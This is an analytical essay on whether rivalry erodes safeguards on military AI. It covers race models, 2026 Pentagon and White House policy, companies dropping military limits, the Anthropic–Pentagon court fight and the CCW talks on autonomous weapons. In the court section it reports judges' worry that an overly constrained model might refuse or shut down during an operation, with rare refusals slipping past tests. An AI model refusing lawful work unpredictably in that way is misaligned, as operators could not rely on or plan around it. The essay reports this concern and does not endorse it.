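People also respond to competition in ways that the level of risk doesn't explain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and the unsafe move had a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback, which was more likely the larger their share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%.

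Players' caution didn't differ significantly between 60% and 90%, although by the earlier model's thresholds they should have been much more careful at 90%. A player's general appetite for risk didn't predict unsafe moves either, but the opponent's last move did. If a player was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for that was weaker.

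Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their preregistered hypotheses failed, so the experiment should be repeated. The players weren't generals, and they risked only losing some money. Still, the results suggest that frightening estimates of risk won't restrain an arms race unless the rival's behavior also changes.

### Do safeguards really slow an army down?

The models of AI races don't support the strongest version of this fear, the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that only actors willing to undermine safety stay in the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a big enough lead can choose total safety. All the models also assume that precautions slow development, which isn't always true.

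In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world. This is clearly true of weapons, since a drone that attacks its own side's tanks is useless however early it arrives. Rushing can also waste time. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its satellite programme, and its launch attempt that December failed.

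Rivalry should therefore erode safeguards that protect other people more than it erodes tests of whether a weapon works. Ukraine tests drone guidance modules in the middle of a war because its soldiers need modules that hit their targets. But an attacker that skips a search for recent images of a building before a strike loses no soldiers if the building turns out to be a school.

Self-interest leads a military to test its weapons only up to a point. The first month of testing may reveal flaws that would have ruined the weapon, while the twelfth reveals only a few rare ones. A commander who expects an attack in the spring will probably skip the twelfth month. The rare flaws that remain could include the ones that start a war by accident, since those may appear only when the two sides' systems interact.

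### Is there an arms race at all?

Some experts reject the idea of an AI arms race. After the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was potentially losing one to China, *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about military technology, also states that "there is no AI arms race" in the abstract of *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021).

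In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget. Partly for that reason, he sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed force whose culture is best suited to using the technology.

This is a good reason to avoid comparisons with the nuclear build-up, but it has little bearing on safeguards. An army can shorten a legal review without a bigger budget, and may even save money by doing so. Scharre doesn't claim otherwise. He wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems. He has since told TIME that he worries about accidents with weaponised AI, and that this is a minority view among national-security experts, who tend to care more about staying ahead.

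The stag hunt shows how perception alone could erode safeguards. Both states would rather keep a safeguard, but each drops it if sufficiently convinced that the other will, so talk of a race can start one. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to build it, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose. That judgement may not extend to weapons. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that China and Russia have set 2028–2030 as a target for major military automation.

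The idea that one side will win outright is also doubtful. Armies adopt targeting software and drones over many years, with no point at which one side has finally won, although President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The rivalry is therefore a repeated game. Jervis explains that refusing to cooperate is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not in one that repeats indefinitely. A state that expects to face the same rival next year has to consider how the rival will respond.

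R. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Governments can bargain, threaten, punish and change their minds, which a table with four rows leaves out. The table still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who expects safeguards to survive competition should be able to say whether accidents are more harmful than they look, or falling behind is less dangerous than it looks.

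### Does dropping the rules buy a lead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, challenges the idea that falling behind is so dangerous. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but argues that the sacrifice fails even as a way to compete, because it depends on three assumptions.

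The first assumption is that a lead will last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a rival catches up that quickly, a country permanently gives up its safeguards for a short-lived advantage. But the figures come from early 2025, and general test scores don't measure how well an army uses its software. If Scharre is right that adoption matters most, a military lead could outlast a lead in the technology.

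The second assumption is that rules slow innovation a great deal. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed it up by reducing uncertainty about what the law will allow. But much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. Emissions limits may lead a carmaker to invent a better engine, but it is harder to see how having to wait for a lawyer's approval would lead an army to innovate.

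Abiri rejects the third claim, that a country is safer overall if it races without rules, because dropping them would make cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda harder to stop, help more people build biological weapons and eventually lead to AI that nobody can control. When every country believes that racing without rules will make it safer, they all end up less safe. These dangers mostly concern civilian AI, so the argument is weaker against an army that wants to relax its own targeting rules while the government keeps strict ones for everyone else.

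If Abiri is right that leads vanish, both the gain of 2 and the loss of 6 in the two-state example would shrink. Once that loss is smaller than the harm from accidents, a state should keep its safeguards even if its rival drops them, without needing trust or a treaty.

One reply is that a short lead can decide a war. Jervis describes the same dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of a crash programme warned that if the Soviet Union built the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to come second. The United States tested its bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. The Soviet Union survived coming second, but that doesn't prove the United States would have been equally safe in that position.

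The argument today is about whether AI could find a country's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles. If it could, even a brief lead might leave the other side defenceless. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's search, and others who expect espionage to erase any advantage quickly. If they are right, a nuclear power can safely be months behind, but leaders who fear otherwise will still feel pressure to hurry.

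A country already at war is less able to wait, because even a short lead is valuable. Suppose a Ukrainian brigade flies 1,000 drones a month and gets AI guidance three months before its enemy finds a countermeasure. At the hit rates CSIS reported, the brigade would score about 1,800 extra hits over those three months.

But most of that lead comes from having the guidance, not from skipping safeguards. Dropping a two-week test gains an army two weeks, or about 300 extra hits if the guidance works, but it also lets faulty guidance into use. Abiri's case is fairly strong for tests like this one. It is weaker for checking whether a building has become a school, because an army that skips that check saves time on every target and loses little itself when it hits the wrong one.

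## Has rivalry eroded safeguards in practice?

Since 2024 the US government and several AI companies have loosened their rules on military AI, and many of them have named China or other competitors as a reason. This fits the theory that racing erodes safeguards. But a government may also cut rules because it dislikes regulation, a company because it wants contracts, and an army because it is losing soldiers every day. All of them can still blame a rival, so their stated reasons alone don't show that rivalry caused the changes.

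### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main US rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that it was meant to make "unintended engagements", attacks on unintended targets, less likely. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, when American strategy already treated China as the main military rival. An official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The revised directive still required designers to allow for appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

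Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has never banned autonomous weapons, so there was less to erode than people often assume. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the directive exists so that the department can field such weapons safely if it needs them, but would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

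On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). The Pentagon had previously accepted AI contracts that included a supplier's own limits on use, but Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, gave the reason that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

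Human Rights Watch thought the January strategy appeared to remove the requirement for human judgment. That seems overstated, because a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV still described the requirement as current policy in June. But Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive it for a particular weapon. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress, but the public might never find out.

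In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose what to fire at. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, but anticipates systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as human on the loop. The Joint Staff cited the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI, which makes this the clearest official link between rivalry and weaker human control. However, the passage comes from a chapter about the future and does not authorise any weapon. In response to news coverage, the Pentagon said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

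President Trump went further on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. It also rescinded a memorandum by President Biden and its guidance, which had prohibited specific uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Trump's memorandum instead requires agencies, in general terms, to follow the Constitution and the law. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

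Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for relying on single suppliers. He added that competitors were deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, but he gave no examples.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for clearer definitions instead of a rewrite. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, argued that rivalry is a reason for caution. He reasoned that if an American weapon caused a serious accident, allies might close their bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego (2026) warned that this would give an adversary a motive to cause such an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded system.

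### Shorter reviews and faster buying

Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, notes that approvals for weapons that shoot down or jam drones have historically been lengthy. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to shorten them. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should now finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. The military services must not repeat each other's safety reviews of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials must give interim approval while the paperwork continues.

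Commanders must also count delay as a risk, which is reasonable in principle. Suppose a base has a 1% chance each week of a drone attack that would kill ten people, and a new jammer would stop it. A 20-week review would then lead to about two deaths on average, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent at least as much harm. The danger is that a commander can easily imagine the attack but does not yet know what flaw the review would find. The memo leaves the rules on using these weapons unchanged. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, but nobody has to sign one for an approval that turns out badly.

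Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. He named it after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights, because he wants cheap drones to beat expensive weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws in time, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

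The measures reported so far concern buying, staffing and command, and do not change when a weapon may fire, but they may still affect safeguards through testing. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This should weed out drones that miss, but will weed out those that hit the wrong people only if somebody counts those people. A similar command proposed in the Senate would have its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review, so the organisation that most wants the systems could also decide whether they work.

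### Other armed forces

It is much harder to tell whether safeguards have eroded in China or Russia. Neither has published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have no earlier rule to compare with present practice. Trump's claim that competitors show little regard for human oversight may be true, but nobody can check it from public documents.

Israel clearly loosened a safeguard, but because of its war with Hamas rather than rivalry in AI. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order given within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. In earlier fighting, officers could usually risk no more than five. AI made this change deadlier by supplying more targets.

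Rivalry can speed up the adoption of AI without removing the rules. Ukraine is under more military pressure than any of these countries, and it has added a safeguard. In September 2026 it tested drone guidance modules and held back one company's product. In November 2024 Britain's defence ministry published a directive, JSP 936, that requires teams to assess the ethical and safety risks of AI systems and makes designated senior officials accountable for them. The government's defence review of June 2025, which called Russia the most pressing threat, then called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors to weapons faster.

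### Limits that AI companies dropped

Three of the largest American AI companies relaxed their limits on military work within 13 months.

| Company | Earlier limit | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: allowed military uses, but not developing weapons or harming people | Clearer rules, and room for national security work such as cyber defence |
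| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024: let US security agencies and their contractors use them | Competition with China over open models |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: dropped both pledges | A global competition for AI leadership, which democracies should lead |

Meta's change best fits the theory of racing. Days earlier, news broke that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Llama. The Pentagon had obeyed Meta's ban on military use, but the ban did nothing to stop China because anyone can download the model.

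Google made its pledges in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. China was already an AI power then, and the project's founding memo had cited America's rivals the year before. In its new principles, Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer names anything it refuses to build. By 2025 staff had less influence and the Pentagon was buying more. In July that year, the Pentagon gave Google an agreement worth up to $200 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the company's annual revenue. This one contract can't explain the change, but the whole market for government computing is far larger.

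### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had also accommodated military work, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The policy for Pentagon users had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. In July 2025 the company won its own agreement worth up to $200 million.

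That autumn, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for its three million staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not been written with AI surveillance in mind. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

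Relations worsened after the US operation on 3 January that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as this one. Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

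Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it provide Claude without limits.

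Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal. Claude was still built into the main US targeting system when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February.

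Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, by Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, protected the company while her court considered the case. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime.

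On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. The company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, since they were still negotiating with the company and discussing its newest model, Mythos.

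The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Katsas therefore did not need to find a bad motive, and he accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". He reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever, and that each new version could bring new refusals. The majority called it "deeply sobering" that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

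This fear is more plausible than the claim about secret access. Tests before installation would catch a model that often refuses military tasks, but they could miss one that refuses only in rare circumstances, just as tests of a targeting system miss rare mistakes. But the argument applies to every company that trains its model to refuse anything, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

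Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded from nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", that "manipulate" means deliberate deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the two courts disagree about motive, based on much the same evidence. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

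For now the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, both those imposed by other agencies and those covering contractors' unrelated business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

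Keeping the limits has been expensive for Anthropic but not ruinous. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Yet it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company had ever raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). The next day Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint was broader than the one in the court record, where only the two limits remained in dispute.

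### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

In the government's view, an AI company shouldn't choose the military's wars, just as an aircraft maker doesn't. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a software company. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the tools will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, a requirement no army could plan around.

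Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a moderate version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's best argument is that the people who build a system know how it fails. A manufacturer that knows its engine stalls in the cold should say so, and a customer can't justify ignoring the warning as a defence of democracy. The limit on autonomous weapons was largely a technical judgement of this kind, and the Pentagon could have tested whether it was right.

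The limit on surveillance was more political. US agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn all of those records into profiles of individuals. If Congress never considered that possibility, restricting the model to "lawful" uses gives people little protection. But it is also fair to question whether Anthropic has a mandate to protect them.

The government did not need to punish the company to keep control. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The Pentagon answered that contractors' products also used Claude, so ending its own contract would not have removed the model. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could make a clean break without examining every use. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that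 former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials say Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

Trump has since turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. His June memorandum requires agencies to prevent companies from disabling or restricting AI systems that the military depends on. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), it also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is slightly narrower. It applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

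The argument for elected government supports Congress at least as well as it supports the Pentagon. Where Congress has passed no law, "any lawful use" means any use the executive has not ruled out for itself. A Senate committee has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Senate's rules may not be in the final bill. If they became law, companies would have much less reason to write their own.

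### What the government kept or added

The Pentagon has tightened some rules while loosening others. Since September, according to MeriTalk, a person has had to review and approve any change AI makes to safety-critical code, and teams have had to record which models they used. The April targeting doctrine adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns against relying too much on AI output. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. Trump's June memorandum orders standard methods for testing AI in national security and forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's references to civil liberties "lip service".

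Most of these safeguards make AI more reliable for the soldiers who use it. Those that protect people outside the military are vaguer or have lost staff, such as the civilian protection teams that Hegseth cut. Rivalry could explain this pattern, but so could a government caring little about foreign civilians.

### Was rivalry the cause?

The Biden and Trump administrations faced the same rivalry with China but treated safeguards differently. The Biden administration saw China as the main military challenge, yet it kept Directive 3000.09 nearly intact in 2023 and added a list of forbidden uses in 2024. The Trump administration removed the list. The change of government explains that difference better than rivalry does, unless China's progress in between was alarming enough to change the minds of officials who had wanted to keep the rules.

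The Department of Homeland Security, which polices the border and enforces immigration law, has no military rival, but in 2026 it changed its AI policy to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the department's own list of prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the new policy also puts more emphasis on reducing administrative burden. The department kept its ban on arresting people solely because of an AI output. The similarity between its waiver power and the Pentagon's waiver board suggests that a general dislike of bureaucracy explains much of both.

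Rivalry explains the blacklisting of Anthropic even less well. Michael's memo ended with four reasons, all concerning Anthropic's own conduct: its terms, its supposed wish to approve operations, its hostility in the press and its question about a military operation. Mass surveillance of Americans would not help to defeat China either. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had titled part of his January strategy "Out with Utopian Idealism". Both men may sincerely fear China, but they are also pursuing a domestic political dispute.

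The evidence that rivalry has eroded safeguards is stronger where speed against an opponent matters. The Joint Staff expects more autonomous targeting directly because of that need for speed. Faster approval of counter-drone weapons responds to a threat that has already killed thousands of people in Ukraine, so it reflects wartime need more than a race for AI. Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule has mixed origins, since he justified the strategy containing it by the need for military dominance but presented the rule itself as a rejection of idealism.

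Competition between companies may have eroded safeguards more than competition between countries. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's limits because other suppliers had raised no such concerns, and OpenAI took a deal the same day. This closely resembles the race between two states, except that the companies were competing for a contract. If every leading company had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel the companies by law, but no company could be sure that the others would insist.

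Which remedy could work depends on why a safeguard was removed. If Washington removed it out of fear of China, it may not restore it until it has some assurance about what China is doing. But a later president could restore Biden's list of forbidden uses without Beijing's agreement, and Congress could write the two limits Anthropic wanted into law for every supplier.

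## What have international talks on military AI achieved?

Shared rules could give rivals some of that assurance. States have pursued them mainly through the CCW in Geneva, the UN General Assembly in New York and the REAIM summits. After more than a decade, there is still no binding rule written for military AI, but the talks have produced an agreed description of an autonomous weapon, an outline of what a treaty could contain and a plan to finish an agreement by 2028.

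| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Main result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties | Consensus | Outline of rules on autonomous weapons, September 2026 |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Non-binding resolutions every year since 2023 |
| REAIM | States that attend the summits | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Non-binding texts in 2023, 2024 and 2026 |
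| Political Declaration | States that sign up to a US text | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Non-binding principles, 2023 |

### Why one state can block the CCW

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires consensus on agendas and mandates as well as treaties, so one state can stop the others from even starting to negotiate there. This gives the most power to the states that mind failure least. If 127 parties want strict limits and one would be happy with none, the 127 can either accept weaker limits or get no agreement.

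One advantage of consensus is that states are more likely to keep rules they could have blocked. The parties still managed to ban blinding lasers by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But few armies had plans that depended on blinding lasers, while the Pentagon is building a command around autonomous weapons.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, so a government that dislikes one can keep its own weapons legal by staying out. Blocking the protocol also prevents the other parties from using the CCW to set a standard that the government's allies, suppliers and critics would later expect it to meet.

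### The first ten years

Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties adopted 11 guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles did not require any army to change or give up a weapon.

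A review conference in December 2021 tried to go further and failed. By then 40 countries wanted new law, including China, though it wanted the law to cover only the use of the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support. It argued that a non-binding text would clarify what the law requires, while Russia didn't want to commit itself in advance, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. The parties reaffirmed the 2019 principles and gave the experts ten more days of talks in 2022.

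In November 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which mostly meant without deciding whether it would be legally binding. This let American and Russian diplomats discuss the content of rules that their governments might never accept as law. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

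### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Many states favour a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), shows what this could look like. It would prohibit using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It would also prohibit using a weapon whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

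For all other autonomous weapons, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission, for instance by learning in flight, without human intervention. They should also ensure that somebody can switch it off in time or that it can disable itself.

Under the draft, a commander could send a tank-hunting drone over ten square kilometres of empty farmland for an hour, with a limit of three attacks and a working off switch. Sending the same drone over a whole province for two days would probably be illegal, because nobody could say in advance what it would hit or who would be nearby. The two tiers therefore apply to ways of using a weapon as well as to the weapons themselves.

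The draft's prohibitions add less than they seem to, because using a weapon that can't comply with the law is already illegal. Its regulations are more specific and could change what armies do, but they are mostly worded as things states "should" do. The draft did not include a ban on targeting people, which would have been a new prohibition.

### What the group cut in September 2026

WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned delegates in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". The deletions were speeding up by the last week of talks, which ended in September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the removal of a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain"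 from these activities, but some delegations refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. In den Bosch thought "should" might weaken duties that states already have, so he removed the whole paragraph and left the subject for possible future negotiations.

Delegates weakened the revised draft further, even though Switzerland had called it the minimum needed to move forward and Brazil had said further dilution would be untenable. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The table shows what the group cut and kept.

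| Subject | Earlier drafts | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States must refrain | Cut |
| Design and development | Rules apply from the start | Cut |
| Law covered | All international law | Humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Commanders should consider it | Cut |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Required | Cut |
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Restricted | Kept |
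| Human judgement and control | Needed to comply with the law | Kept |
| Legal reviews and accountability | Included | Kept |

Without the references to design and development, the text focuses more on the officer who uses a weapon. By the time the officer uses it, engineers have determined what it can recognise. The narrower legal scope matters outside war, because human rights law is what limits a police force or border guard that acquires such a weapon.

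The July 2026 draft included a requirement for predictability and reliability that was not in the December 2025 draft, and the September text dropped it. Some delegations objected that words such as "explainability" were not agreed terms of humanitarian law and had no shared meaning. The American delegate said he wanted the text to distinguish clearly between existing law and anything new. Undefined terms do make a rule hard to enforce, because each army can read it differently, but the group could have defined them instead of deleting them. Part of the requirement may survive indirectly, because officers can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably.

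The agreed description of an autonomous weapon is probably the group's most useful product. On the last day, the chair recorded how delegates should read it, according to another automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The description applies to what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for, so a government can't exempt a weapon by giving it a harmless purpose. A system counts as autonomous if soldiers choose a category, such as tanks, and it picks which tanks to attack, but apparently not if they choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. A drone that its operator has locked onto a truck would then fall outside the description. So, perhaps, would one that an officer sends against a particular column of 60 vehicles, even if one of the vehicles turns out to be an ambulance.

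Türkiye accepted the text only on the understanding that it created no new duties and did not require constant human control. Its delegate also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The delegates thus agreed on the wording but not on its purpose. They finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, having stopped the clock so that the agreement could carry Friday's date.

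### The November 2026 mandate

The next review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the parties start negotiating rules. Russia had repeated in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss would settle none of the open issues.

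The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections over procedure, and that the final session ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate" instead. The experts now have two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

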